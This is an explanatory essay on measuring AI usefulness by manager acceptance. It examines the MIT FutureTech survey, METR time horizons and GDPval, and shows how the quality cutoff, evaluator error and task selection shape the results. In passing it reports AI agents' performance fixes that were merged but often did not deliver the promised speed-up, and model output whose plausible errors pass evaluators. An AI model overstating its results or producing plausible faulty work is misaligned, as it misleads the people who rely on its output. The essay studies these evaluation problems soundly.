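# Manager acceptance as a measure of how useful AI work is, and what the quality cutoff does to the results

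## What it means for AI work to be accepted

Manager acceptance measures how well AI systems do ordinary work. Someone who has done a job looks at what a model produced for one of that job's tasks and judges whether a manager would use it without changes. Researchers then report the share of outputs that pass. In similar methods, the judge is a client, a fellow professional or the maintainer of a software project. Economists and forecasters read these percentages as signs of how much work AI could take over, so the exact meaning of "accepted" matters.

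In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had language models write out three separate restaurant bills for a party of five after the till stopped working at 5:45 p.m. Food was taxed at 8% and alcohol at 10%, starters were half price until six, the manager had waived the charge for the nachos, and one guest had a $15 gift card. Two of the bills shared a $12 plate of calamari, so each should have included $3 for it, half of the discounted price of $6. One model got this right. Another put $6 on both bills, under the label "Half Calamari (Happy Hour 50% off)", because it halved the price only once. With tax, one bill came to $63.08 instead of $59.84 and the other to $13.08 instead of $9.84, so the table would have paid $6.48 too much.

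The study is a large survey by the MIT FutureTech research group. People with experience in the relevant occupation rated each answer by how a hypothetical manager would view it, and in particular whether it was usable without edits. The person who rated these bills noted factual errors in the $6 version.

### Why researchers ask people

Most office work can't be checked with a calculator, as a restaurant bill can. Two other tasks in the same survey, for example, have no answer key. One is to plan a half-hour video call with a student who has dyslexia and an essay due tomorrow. The other is to make a slide deck for a customer's executives about a software project that is running three weeks late.

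Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) judged the tasks in *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks, too complex to grade automatically, so they relied mainly on experts from each occupation. Those experts often weighed structure, style, format and relevance along with correctness. This seems hard to avoid, since a report with the right numbers is still bad if its layout makes it unreadable.

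Even in software, where programmers write automated tests that either pass or fail, work can pass the tests and still not be acceptable. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none could have gone into the project as it was. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or faulty documentation. Automated tests can miss documentation problems because it is hard to write a test for whether an explanation is clear.

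The zero is weak evidence today because it comes from a small sample and an early-2025 model in a basic set-up, and the two projects have unusually strict standards. The list of things the test-writers had no way to check is more relevant now.

### Accepted, correct, worth having

So researchers ask people whether they would accept the work, but readers of the results mostly want to know whether an organisation would gain by using the model. Between these two questions is a third, whether the work is correct. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another, and the bills show how the answers can differ.

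A busy manager might well accept the $6 version of the bill even though it is wrong, because the label reads "50% off" and $6 is half of $12. A manager could also reject a correct bill because the restaurant lays out its bills differently. Even a bill that is both correct and accepted may be no use if producing it with AI takes longer than doing the job without it. Survey participants estimated that the job takes a person about five minutes. A server who has to type in the whole order, check three bills and then copy them out by hand, as the task requires, could easily spend longer.

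Rejected work can still be useful. METR estimated that the submissions that had passed the tests would take 26 minutes to repair on average. The full set of tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. The repair times are rough guesses by people who didn't write the original code. Still, a draft that needs this kind of repair might help someone, and it counts as a failure when the standard is "usable as is".

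*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines utility as what a person can achieve after using the system, minus what the same person could achieve before. "Before" can mean before the person ever used the system, or today with the system switched off. A restaurant server who relies on a model for a year might look much faster by the second comparison, partly because the server's own arithmetic has gotten worse. An evaluator sees only the output, so they can't make either comparison.

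The paper calls the general mistake proxy displacement, which means treating something easy to measure as if it were the thing of interest, without evidence that the two go together. One of its 28 examples is a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, which missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong internal validation. Because the examples were all documented problems, they show that the gap between the measure and the thing of interest can be wide, but not how often it is.

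### Ratings, cutoffs and curves

A few statistical terms make it possible to be more exact about all this. Suppose ten bills receive these ratings, on a scale from 1 (start again from scratch) to 9 (better than an average worker's):

3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9

This is an ordered rating scale. An 8 is better than a 7, but the step from 7 to 8 may not be as big as the step from 6 to 7. To turn the ratings into an acceptance rate, the researcher picks a cutoff, the lowest rating that counts as success, and calculates the percentage of outputs rated at or above it. The rate here is 70% with a cutoff of 7, 40% with a cutoff of 8, and 20% with a cutoff of 9. The bills are the same in each case, so an acceptance rate means very little without its cutoff. On the MIT scale, 7 is the lowest rating for work that needs no edits, and a 6 counts as a failure just as a 1 does.

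Statisticians often convert such rates into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. At 70% the odds are 7 to 3, or about 2.33, and the logarithm of that is 0.85. At 50% the log-odds are zero, and at 20% they are −1.39. The point of the conversion is that percentages run into walls at 0 and 100 while log-odds have no limits, so one can fit a straight line to log-odds without ever predicting a success rate of 110%. Turned back into percentages, the straight line becomes an S-shaped logistic curve:

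$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of acceptance, *a* sets the height of the curve and *b* sets its slope. In this line of research, *x* is usually the base-10 logarithm of the time a person would need for the task, so raising *x* by 1 means a task ten times as long. In an invented example with time in hours and *a* = 1, a *b* of −0.5 gives predicted acceptance rates of 73% for a one-hour task, 62% for a ten-hour task and 50% for a hundred-hour task. A *b* of −2 gives 73%, 27% and 5%. The effect of a change in log-odds on the acceptance rate depends on the starting rate. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a rate of 50% to 73%, but a rate of 95% only to 98%.

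All of this assumes the evaluator is right, but evaluators can pass work that doesn't meet the need (false acceptance) or turn down work that does (false rejection). Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 restaurant bills right, and an evaluator passes 54 of those along with 10 of the 40 wrong ones. The acceptance rate of 64% is close to the true 60% only because the errors partly cancel, and 10 of the 64 accepted bills are wrong. If a weaker model gets only 20 bills right, the same evaluator, with the same error rates, passes 18 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted bills are wrong.

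Blinded judging, in which the evaluator doesn't know who or what produced the work, guards against prejudice for or against machines. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the labels from everything their experts saw, but they warn that style could still have identified the models. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. Blinding also doesn't stop evaluators from accepting work that merely looks good. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to judge dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible.

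Adding more evaluators has limited value because they can all make the same mistake. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses an old distinction from measurement theory between reliability, which is agreement under the same conditions, and construct validity, which is agreement with what one means to measure. If ten servers all glance at "50% off" and approve the bill, their judgments are reliable even if the bill is wrong.

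### When acceptance can stand in for benefit

Companies that test AI products face a version of this problem every time they change something. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, uses the example of a customer-support agent. A judge can mark whether each reply resolves the customer's problem, but the company cares whether the problem stays resolved, with no hand-off to a human and no second complaint within seven days. The marks can replace a live experiment only if changes in them predict changes in that outcome across a family of comparable product changes.

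That is a stricter demand than the usual checks. Even if a judge agrees with human labels on each reply, and a benchmark ranks models in the order people would, the company still doesn't know whether its next improvement in scores will help any customers. Schultzberg also proves that a well-known condition from clinical trials, that a treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy, isn't enough. The condition can hold perfectly within every experiment even when gains in the proxy are useless for predicting gains in the outcome across experiments.

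For acceptance rates, some of this is simple algebra. Let *q* be the share of outputs that really meet the need, *s* the share of those that the evaluator passes, and *f* the share of the faulty ones that the evaluator passes. Then

$$\text{acceptance rate} = f + (s-f)\,q$$

With the evaluator above (*s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.25), a true gap of 40 points between two models (20% right against 60%) shrinks to a gap of 26 points in acceptance rate (38% against 64%). The models are still ranked correctly, but this depends on the evaluator judging both models' work equally well. Suppose a third model gets only half its bills right but makes its errors so plausible that the evaluator passes 60% of the faulty ones. Its acceptance rate is 75%, the highest of the three. Schultzberg makes this point about language models acting as judges, and the same arithmetic applies to human judges.

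Getting from correct work to benefit takes further assumptions. In the worst case, which medical statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the proxy and a better proxy is good for the patient on average, yet the treatment harms the patient. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes ways to rule this out. The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose each sound accepted answer saves ten minutes, each accepted answer with a hidden fault wastes an hour, and rejected answers make no difference. With the old model, managers accept 60 answers in 100, of which 3 hide a fault, and the office saves 390 minutes. With the new model, they accept 70, of which 8 hide a fault, and the office saves only 140 minutes despite the higher acceptance rate. In both cases, an accepted answer saves more time on average than a rejected one.

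Acceptance can stand in for benefit when hidden faults are about as common and as serious as before, when the time saved exceeds the time spent on prompting and checking, and when the tasks that evaluators saw resemble the organisation's own. The last condition is doubtful more often than one might think. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluations at Work* that two organisations can perform the same task in the US Labor Department's catalogue quite differently, with different standards and different chances of recovering from a mistake. They add that tests of people don't always predict performance at work either. The American medical school entrance exam predicts later multiple-choice results but not clinical performance in the first year of residency.

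Even a proxy that works can stop working without the firm noticing, because a firm that uses accepted output without following up no longer collects the outcomes that would reveal a change. Schultzberg's remedy is to pick some of those cases at random and test them properly anyway. He tried the method on 183 past experiments from the archive of the website Upworthy. The score was only weakly related to the real outcome, although both were measured precisely, and under his rule every experiment still needed a live test. These experiments were in web publishing, not office work, so the result doesn't estimate how well manager acceptance would work, but it is a reason to test acceptance against real outcomes directly.

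### Four kinds of acceptance

How well an acceptance rate measures benefit also depends on what the evaluator did, and researchers use "acceptance" for quite different acts.

In the MIT survey, a worker guesses what a hypothetical manager would think. The method's main advantage is that it is cheap enough to repeat over thousands of tasks. But no customer receives the bill, and the worker loses nothing by guessing wrong.

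A professional's finished work is a firmer standard for comparison. In GDPval, experts ranked unlabelled work on the same task, some of it by people and some by models. But a ranking has no pass mark, so a model's work can rank below an excellent professional's even though any manager would have accepted it, or above a poor professional's even though nobody should use it.

Acceptance can also be measured through trial decisions by people who make the real decisions for a living. METR (2026) had four active maintainers of open-source projects review code changes as they normally would, except that nothing they approved would go into the project. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, some of them years earlier, and approved only about 68%. Some of the rejections must be false, unless the projects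 were wrong to accept those changes. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

The last kind of acceptance is a real decision, where someone has to live with the result. In software, the decision is whether to merge a proposed change, which makes it part of the project. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found average merge rates ranging from 45% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. Having to live with the result may make people careful, but real decisions also depend on things other than the work. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied changes by AI agents that were supposed to make software run faster. Maintainers merged 70% of an agent's fixes when it had a good record in the project, and roughly a third otherwise. When the researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes,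 18 delivered the promised speed-up, 3 delivered less than promised, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower.

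## How the MIT survey turns ratings into an acceptance rate

Mertens and colleagues gave language models thousands of small work problems like the restaurant bills, and 60% of the answers got a rating of 7 or higher. That percentage depends on which tasks the researchers included, how long the answers could be, who judged them and which judgments the researchers kept. They had a reason for each of these choices, but several of the choices probably raise the percentage.

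### From a job description to a written problem

The tasks come from the 18,786 listed in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. Many are physical, so the researchers first had GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only language model would save an average worker on each task without loss of quality. They kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) with an estimated saving of at least 10%. This is a low threshold. Eloundou and colleagues used 50% in an earlier, similar classification.

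Even so, the screening changes which tasks the acceptance rate covers. If every excluded task counted as a failure, the rate would fall from 60% to about 38%. That calculation still gives every task equal weight, although some tasks make up more of people's jobs than others.

GPT-4's instructions told it to count technology that might reach the market within the next 12 to 24 months, so the selection of tasks partly reflects a guess about the future. A self-described layperson who worked with several chatbots objects to this in *Rising Tides*, a blog post about the March version of the paper. The instruction probably doesn't inflate the results, because a broad selection includes tasks that models find hard, and those lower the acceptance rate.

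GPT-5 then wrote six task instances for each remaining task. A task instance is a concrete example of the task that a model can answer. For the task of assigning duties and scheduling shifts, GPT-5 invented a weekend at a 150-room hotel. The manager has at most 760 hours of labour, two housekeepers off on Saturday, a broken lift and a wedding that evening. Shifts can last at most ten hours, and staff must have at least twelve hours of rest between them. GPT-5 had to fit all this into about 150 words.

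GPT-5 also checked the instances. Each had to require only a text response, contain all the information needed and represent a meaningful part of the original task. The instructions for the last check give the example of a home health aide, whose task is to help clients bathe, eat and dress. Writing a procedure for helping someone eat would cover 0–10% of that task. GPT-5 replaced instances that failed, up to ten times per task, and the researchers dropped 232 tasks that still had too few passing instances. That left 11,536 tasks with 69,216 instances in total.

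Giving the model all the information it needs may well raise the acceptance rate more than any other choice in the survey. A real hotel manager has to find out that the linen will arrive late on Saturday and remember which trainee can't work alone. In the survey, GPT-5 made up such facts in advance, so the model doing the task didn't have to gather them. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that supplying this information may be difficult or costly in practice, and that regulations may restrict it.

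Detailed task descriptions give participants something definite to judge. Kalamova, in an OECD publication, describes earlier studies in which experts rated AI on occupational tasks and complained of ambiguous descriptions and missing context. When the description specifies the hotel, the staff and the rules, participants can tell what "schedule shifts" means.

GPT-5 wrote the survey's problems, decided whether a language model had enough information to solve them, and was also one of the models that answered them. This might favour GPT-5 over its competitors, or favour language models in general. Problems written by workers would be a good comparison.

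### One prompt and 700 words

The researchers collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Some, such as Llama 2 7B, were small and already old when the survey began, and others, such as GPT-5, were among the best then available. The 60% therefore doesn't describe any particular model. For the leading models of the third quarter of 2025, Mertens and colleagues put the rate above 70% on tasks of about an hour and a half.

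Every model got the same prompt and ran with its default settings. This keeps the comparison fair, but the survey counts only the first attempt, which makes it a stricter test than ordinary use. Someone who gets a confusing hotel roster can ask for the hours in a table, and the second attempt may be fine.

The models also had to keep their answers to 700 words, because each participant had to read five. The limit makes no difference to a restaurant bill, but it matters for bigger jobs. One instance asks for a nine-month leadership programme at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, including selection criteria, a curriculum, coaching, job rotations and a plan for measuring results, within a budget of $150,000. The estimated time is one week, and a person who spent that long on it would presumably hand in more than 700 words.

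In 700 words, a model can only sketch such a programme. Participants might mark the sketch down for being thin. They might also accept it as a good answer to the question asked, even though it barely covers the details most likely to go wrong, such as staffing three shifts while people are away on training. The second effect seems stronger, because the people writing the instances were told to choose problems that a good answer could deal with in three pages or less. If so, the word limit makes models look better, especially on long tasks. This matters because the survey's best-known finding is that acceptance falls only slowly as tasks get longer.

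### Asking a worker what a manager would think

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for research. They had to live in the United States, have at least six months' experience in the occupation and have a platform approval rating of at least 75%. Each chose a task from a list for their occupation, read an instance of it and rated five models' answers on this scale:

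| Rating | Usefulness | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not useful | Requires complete rework (needs to be started over from scratch) |
| 2 | Not useful | Requires extensive rework (almost everything needs to be changed) |
| 3 | Not useful | Requires substantial rework (most elements need to be changed) |
| 4 | Useful with edits | Requires major edits (needs substantial work) |
| 5 | Useful with edits | Requires moderate edits (needs some work) |
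| 6 | Useful with edits | Requires minor edits (needs some refinement) |
| 7 | Useful as is | Requires no edits to be minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Useful as is | Requires no edits to be of average quality |
| 9 | Useful as is | Requires no edits to be of superior quality |

Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 all mean that the answer needs no edits, and they differ only in how good it is.

The scale combines how much editing an answer needs with how good it is, and the two don't always match. An excellent hotel roster with one wrong starting time needs a minor edit, so on a literal reading it gets a 6 and fails, while a mediocre roster without mistakes gets a 7 and passes. Many human first drafts would also get a 6, so requiring "no edits" is in one way stricter than what managers expect from their staff. The standard is also lenient, because an answer only has to be "minimally sufficient" to pass. *Rising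 Tides* gives the example of a legal brief, which is of little use at that level if someone has to verify all of it.

A 9 means only that the work is better than average, so a roster slightly better than a typical hotel manager's would get the same rating as the best roster ever written. At least a tenth of all the ratings are already 9s, so the scale can measure only limited further improvement by the best models.

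Participants had to guess a manager's view, though they didn't need to have managed anyone. Workers know a lot about what their managers send back, but their ratings combine their opinion of the answer with their experience of particular bosses. Two servers could agree that a bill is a bit sloppy and still rate it 5 and 7 because one has a stricter manager.

Older participants were more accepting, which is a small sign that it matters who does the rating. With education, income and other characteristics held constant, an age difference of 30 years corresponds to a difference of about four percentage points at an acceptance rate of 60%.

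One person rated all five answers to a task instance, so a lenient participant raises all five ratings. This has little effect on comparisons between models on the same problem, but it raises the overall acceptance rate. Mertens and colleagues account for this grouping when they calculate their margins of error. That addresses differences between participants, but if most participants are too lenient, the whole rate is too high and the margins of error won't reflect it. No one else rated the same answers, so the survey doesn't measure how often another worker would have agreed.

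The hotel rosters show that participants reward work whose correctness is easy to see, as a real manager would. A participant found one roster confusing and noted missing steps. It included a claim that it met the 760-hour limit but didn't show the hours. The shifts add up to 402 hours, so the claim was correct, but a manager would have to do the sum to find out. The roster also gave no names, so nobody could check the rest periods. The better roster had 35 lines of shifts with the hours beside them, and they add up to the stated total of 514.

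Nobody told the participants that AI had written the answers. *Rising Tides* doubts that they were unaware of it, because Prolific advertises itself to AI developers. Eye on A.I. (2026), a podcast that interviewed Prolific's chief executive, also describes the platform as a way for AI labs to find people to evaluate their systems. A regular user who sees five similarly structured answers to one work problem will probably guess that AI wrote them. It is hard to say whether guessing this makes people rate the answers more strictly or more leniently.

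The same blog post suggests that participants may get tired or charitable when they judge longer tasks, which would make AI look better at long tasks than it is. Tiredness from reading can't explain much, because the 700-word limit is the same for a one-week task as for a five-minute one. But longer tasks can be harder to check. A server can recalculate a bill in a few minutes, while no one can find out during an online survey whether a leadership programme would work. It would be natural for participants to give such an answer the benefit of the doubt.

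### Which problems and ratings stayed in

Before rating anything, participants had to confirm that they understood the task instance and that it was realistic and representative of the task. If they answered no to any of these questions, they received a different instance. If one participant judged an instance unrealistic or unrepresentative, it was permanently removed from the survey.

A check like this is necessary when a language model invents the problems, but people in the same occupation can do very different work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, an article about GDPval, gives the example of recreation workers. A camp director might mostly manage activities and equipment rentals, while someone at a city community centre spends far more time on scheduling and paperwork. Either could reject a problem that the other deals with every week.

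After rating the answers, participants said whether they had enough information to judge them, and the researchers excluded the data of anyone who said no. The remaining problems are clear ones that participants felt able to judge. Real requests at work are often muddled, and models may do worse on them. Measuring the effect would require giving the models the rejected instances too.

The researchers excluded about 43% of their initial data and collected replacements. They removed the 11.6% of participants who failed more than one of four attention checks. They also removed people who gave implausible time estimates, contradicted themselves, rushed through the pages or gave nearly the same rating to everything. Most of these rules are hard to object to, but the one about similar ratings is riskier because someone who honestly thinks all five answers are fine looks the same as someone who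 isn't reading. If the rule caught many honest people, the survey lost problems on which every model did well or every model did badly.

The final sample has 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 task instances from 6,648 tasks. About 41% of these ratings come from participants who failed exactly one attention check. For a task of median length (2.75 hours), the fitted curves predict an acceptance rate of 60% among participants who failed no checks and 61% among those who failed one, so mild inattention hardly affects the overall rate. However, it does seem to make the differences between models less clear. Newer models get better ratings in both groups, but the improvement per year of release date is about a fifth smaller among participants who failed one check.

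Participants saw the answers in a fixed order until early February 2026 and in a random order after that. The fixed order affects 12,640 ratings, and it can penalise whichever model comes last if people judge the fifth answer more harshly than the first. The acceptance rate at the median task length is nearly the same in both sets of ratings, 59% with the fixed order and 61% with the random one. The sets differ more in how fast acceptance falls with task length. A task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of acceptance by 0.36 in the early data and by 0.24 in the later data.

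Mertens and colleagues corrected the early ratings for position and pooled all the data again. The decline was 0.26, compared with 0.27 before the correction, and they conclude that the order makes no meaningful difference. This seems right for the pooled results. The gap between the early and later data is too large to be easily explained by chance, but the two periods also had different participants and tasks, so the order may not be the cause.

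### Guessing how long the work takes

Participants also estimated how long each task would take a person. A tenth of the estimates were half an hour or less, and a tenth were 25 hours or more. In almost all of the data, people made this estimate after reading the five answers, and a good answer can make a task look easy. If this happened often, good answers would tend to have shorter estimates, and acceptance would appear to fall faster with task length than it really does. Random errors in the estimates make the decline look slower, because they mix short tasks with long ones.

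*Rising Tides* finds some of the time estimates implausible, including the week for the leadership programme, which it calls much too generous. One robustness check leaves out the pilot study, in which people estimated the time before seeing any answers. The result barely changes, but the pilot makes up only 0.6% of the data, so the check is very weak evidence about the effect of asking afterwards. Another check supposedly uses only estimates made beforehand and gives a similar result, but it includes all 60,845 ratings, which is hard to reconcile with such a small pilot.

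A simulation in the paper is more informative. METR's researchers had found a much steeper decline on software and research tasks, with the log-odds falling by 1.08 when a task is ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues started from that number and added random errors to the task lengths until the decline shrank to their own 0.27. This took a typical error of a factor of 5.5, such as guessing half an hour for a job that takes two and three-quarter hours. They consider errors that large implausible, which is fair for people estimating tasks from their own occupation. But the simulation covers only random errors, so it can't rule out that people systematically overestimate the longest tasks or that the answers influenced the estimates.

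### Results by occupation

O\*NET sorts occupations into job families, and the acceptance rate at a cutoff of 7 ranges from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The 69.0% covers only the written side of those jobs, because the screening had already removed the repairs, which a language model can't do.

The March version of the paper, which had about 17,000 ratings, shows the same pattern more widely. The acceptance rate was 71.0% in construction and 70.6% in transportation, but 55.9% in computing and mathematics and 52.7% in management. The written parts of manual jobs may be easier, or lawyers and managers may have higher standards for written work than technicians do. The survey can't separate these explanations because each group judged only answers for its own occupation.

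Some of the March numbers came from very few ratings. Repair work had a rate of 72.5% from 120 ratings, which covered roughly 24 task instances. Even if all 120 ratings had been independent, the margin of error would have been about eight points either way. Legal work had a rate of 46.8% from 250 ratings. Both extremes moved towards the middle in July, as one would expect when small samples grow. Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school about the July results, still gives "more than 70%" for repair work.

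The overall rate also depends on which occupations are in the sample. The survey has covered 58% of its target tasks so far, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that it over-represents occupations that are easy to recruit from online. If the under-represented occupations are harder to automate, the 60% rate is too high. Mertens and colleagues also leave out the cost of deploying a model in a firm. For these reasons, Murray reports, Mertens warns against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

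### Models up to August 2025

The newest models in the survey date from August 2025, so its acceptance rates don't describe the models of late 2026. The first wave of data collection ran until July 2026, but the list of models stayed the same. The July paper still seems to be the latest account of the survey, since *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026), an October interview with Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, links to that version.

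Newer models would presumably get higher ratings on the same problems, but there is no good way to estimate the new acceptance rate from other tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from that research group. None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for its own employees. That standard may be well above "minimally sufficient", and real tasks from inside an organisation differ from 150-word problems that include all the facts.

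## How the cutoff changes estimated capability, time horizon and progress

The 60% acceptance rate in the MIT survey counts every rating of 7 or higher as acceptance. With a cutoff of 8, the same 60,845 ratings give 49.7%, and with a cutoff of 9 they give 27%. Moving from 7 to 8 lowers the rate by only about ten percentage points, but the choice of cutoff matters far more when researchers use these ratings to calculate how long a task AI can handle and how fast it is improving.

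### How many answers only just pass

Subtracting one rate from the next gives the share of answers at each rating. About 10% got exactly 7, 23% got 8 and 27% got 9, while the other 40% got 6 or lower. So only about one in six accepted answers was minimally sufficient (a 7), and nearly half got the highest rating (a 9).

Roughly 65% of answers from the leading models of late 2025 were rated 7 *or higher*. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026), an article in Fortune, instead reported that models "scored a 7" in roughly 65% of tasks, under a headline saying that most of the time AI is still just "minimally sufficient". The article covered the March version of the paper, but the older data in that version don't support the headline either. For a task of median length, its curves predict a rating of at least 7 about 60% of the time and at least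 8 about 49% of the time, so they predict a rating of exactly 7 only about 11% of the time.

The median rating in the March version was 7, which may have added to the confusion. Only about 11% of the ratings were 7, while 49% were higher and 40% were lower.

Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* describes the 65% more carefully, as tasks completed at a minimally acceptable level. It then says AI could handle 80% to 95% of text-based tasks by 2029, "though only at a 'good enough' level". The word "only" is misleading, because that 80% to 95% would include some tasks done well above the minimum.

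The times in the study are how long a person would need for each task, not how long the models had. Bove describes them as the models' time, writing that models never had more than a 50% chance of a superior rating, however much time they had for the task.

Concluding that a quarter of the answers were excellent would be just as wrong, since a 9 only means better than average. The wording of the scale may also explain why 7s are rare. Someone who sees nothing to change in an answer might choose 8 rather than 7 because "minimally sufficient" sounds like a complaint.

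Raising the cutoff from 7 to 8 lowers the result by 0.42 in log-odds, and raising it from 8 to 9 lowers it by 0.98, more than twice as much.

### What a time horizon measures

A percentage is hard to picture as a level of ability, so METR introduced a measure in units of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it has a predicted 50% chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert would need, which is usually several times longer than the time the model spends.

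Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data up to May 2026 and described how METR collected it. The data covers 228 tasks, mostly in software. METR timed skilled people on each task, typically over about four attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then tried each task several times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to a model's results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

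By this method, GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By May, METR had warned that its tasks were too short to give reliable results above 16 hours. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's new task set includes much longer tasks, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

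On tasks about as long as its 50% horizon, a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

Task times in METR's data and the MIT survey also aren't quite comparable. METR's experts are new to each problem, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks they take longer than someone doing similar work in their own job. The survey's times are estimates by people with experience in the occupation.

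### One set of ratings, three time horizons

Mertens and colleagues publish a fitted line for each cutoff, so anyone can work out a time horizon from their results. The log-odds of acceptance are *a* + *b* log₁₀ *T*, where *T* is the task length in minutes. At 50% acceptance the log-odds are zero, which gives

$$\log_{10} T_{50} = \frac{a}{|b|}$$

when *b* is negative. With a cutoff of 7, that is 1.02 / 0.27, or about 3.78, and 10 to the power of 3.78 is about 6,000 minutes. The last column of this table contains calculations of this kind from the published coefficients, not results that the paper reports:

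| Cutoff | Acceptance rate | Fitted log-odds | Task length at 50% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (minimally sufficient) | 60% | 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ *T* | About 100 hours |
| 8 (average) | 49.7% | 0.57 − 0.26 log₁₀ *T* | About 2.6 hours |
| 9 (superior) | 27% | −0.52 − 0.21 log₁₀ *T* | About 0.2 seconds |

The horizon of a fifth of a second in the bottom row means only that answers don't reach 50% at any task length in the survey when the cutoff is 9. The 100-hour horizon is also doubtful, because nine tenths of the time estimates in the survey were below about 25 hours. Only the 2.6-hour horizon is well within the data.

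Moving the cutoff from 7 to 8 makes the time horizon about 38 times shorter, from 100 hours to 2.6 hours, even though the two curves are never far apart. The predicted acceptance rate falls from 60% to 50% on a 2.6-hour task and from 50% to 40% on a 100-hour task.

The horizon moves so much because the curves are nearly flat. On a gently sloping beach, a small rise in the water moves the waterline a long way, while at a steep bank it hardly moves at all. If the log-odds change by Δ at every task length, the horizon changes by a factor of

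$$10^{\Delta/|b|}$$

Δ between the lines for 7 and 8 is about 0.45 for the shortest tasks. With the slope of −1.08 that Mertens and colleagues estimated from METR's data, a change of 0.45 in the log-odds would change the time horizon only about 2.6-fold. At that slope, a 38-fold change would require the log-odds to rise by 1.7, enough to raise a success rate from 50% to 85%.

In the March version of the paper, the leading models of spring 2024 had a 50% horizon of about three hours with a cutoff of 7, but nine minutes with a cutoff of 8.

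Choices that have nothing to do with quality can also change the estimated time horizon. The fitted lines give a horizon of 30 hours for data collected before the survey began to randomise the order of its answers and 165 hours for data collected afterwards, even though the acceptance rate at the median task length was nearly the same in both periods.

With a cutoff of 7, the formula gives an 80% horizon of less than three seconds, compared with a 50% horizon of 100 hours. With METR's steeper slope, the 80% horizon would be about a nineteenth of the 50% horizon. METR (2026) warns that its 80% horizons aren't fully independent of its 50% horizons, because a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. In the survey, answers to tasks of several hours therefore largely determine the prediction for tasks of three seconds.

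When one model has a much longer time horizon than another, Nguyen and Fithian suggest comparing their success rates on tasks as long as each horizon. If the rates are nearly equal at both lengths, it is misleading to call the difference a large gain in capability. The same test works for comparing two cutoffs. Here the success rates differ by ten points at both lengths, which is small for a 38-fold difference in horizon. Nguyen and Fithian cite the MIT survey as a case in which human time is a poor predictor of AI success.

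METR's data have a similar weakness for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that these tasks are all about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, so a horizon is informative. For the MIT survey, the acceptance rate at a fixed task length is a better summary than a horizon.

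### Why the slopes differ

If a slope of −0.27 is right for office work in general, the length of a task is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it, but the result means much less if the slope is flat because of how the survey measured things. Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for why it is flatter than METR's. METR's tasks include very short ones that models almost never fail, such as producing a single command, but leaving out the shortest tasks only changes METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Averaging over many different models could flatten the survey's curve, but the curves for individual models aren't systematically steeper. Random errors in the time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the gap.

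They think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks tend to have a definite solution, such as finding a subtle bug, while many of the survey's tasks have lots of acceptable answers. They also offer a simple model of why this could affect the slope. Suppose a task is a chain of critical steps, and one fatal mistake ruins the result. The number of steps grows as *T*^γ, where *T* is the task length, and the length of chain a model can complete varies with a spread of σ on a logarithmic scale. The slope is then −γ/σ. It is steep if longer tasks have many more dependent steps, and flat if they don't or if the model's performance is very uneven.

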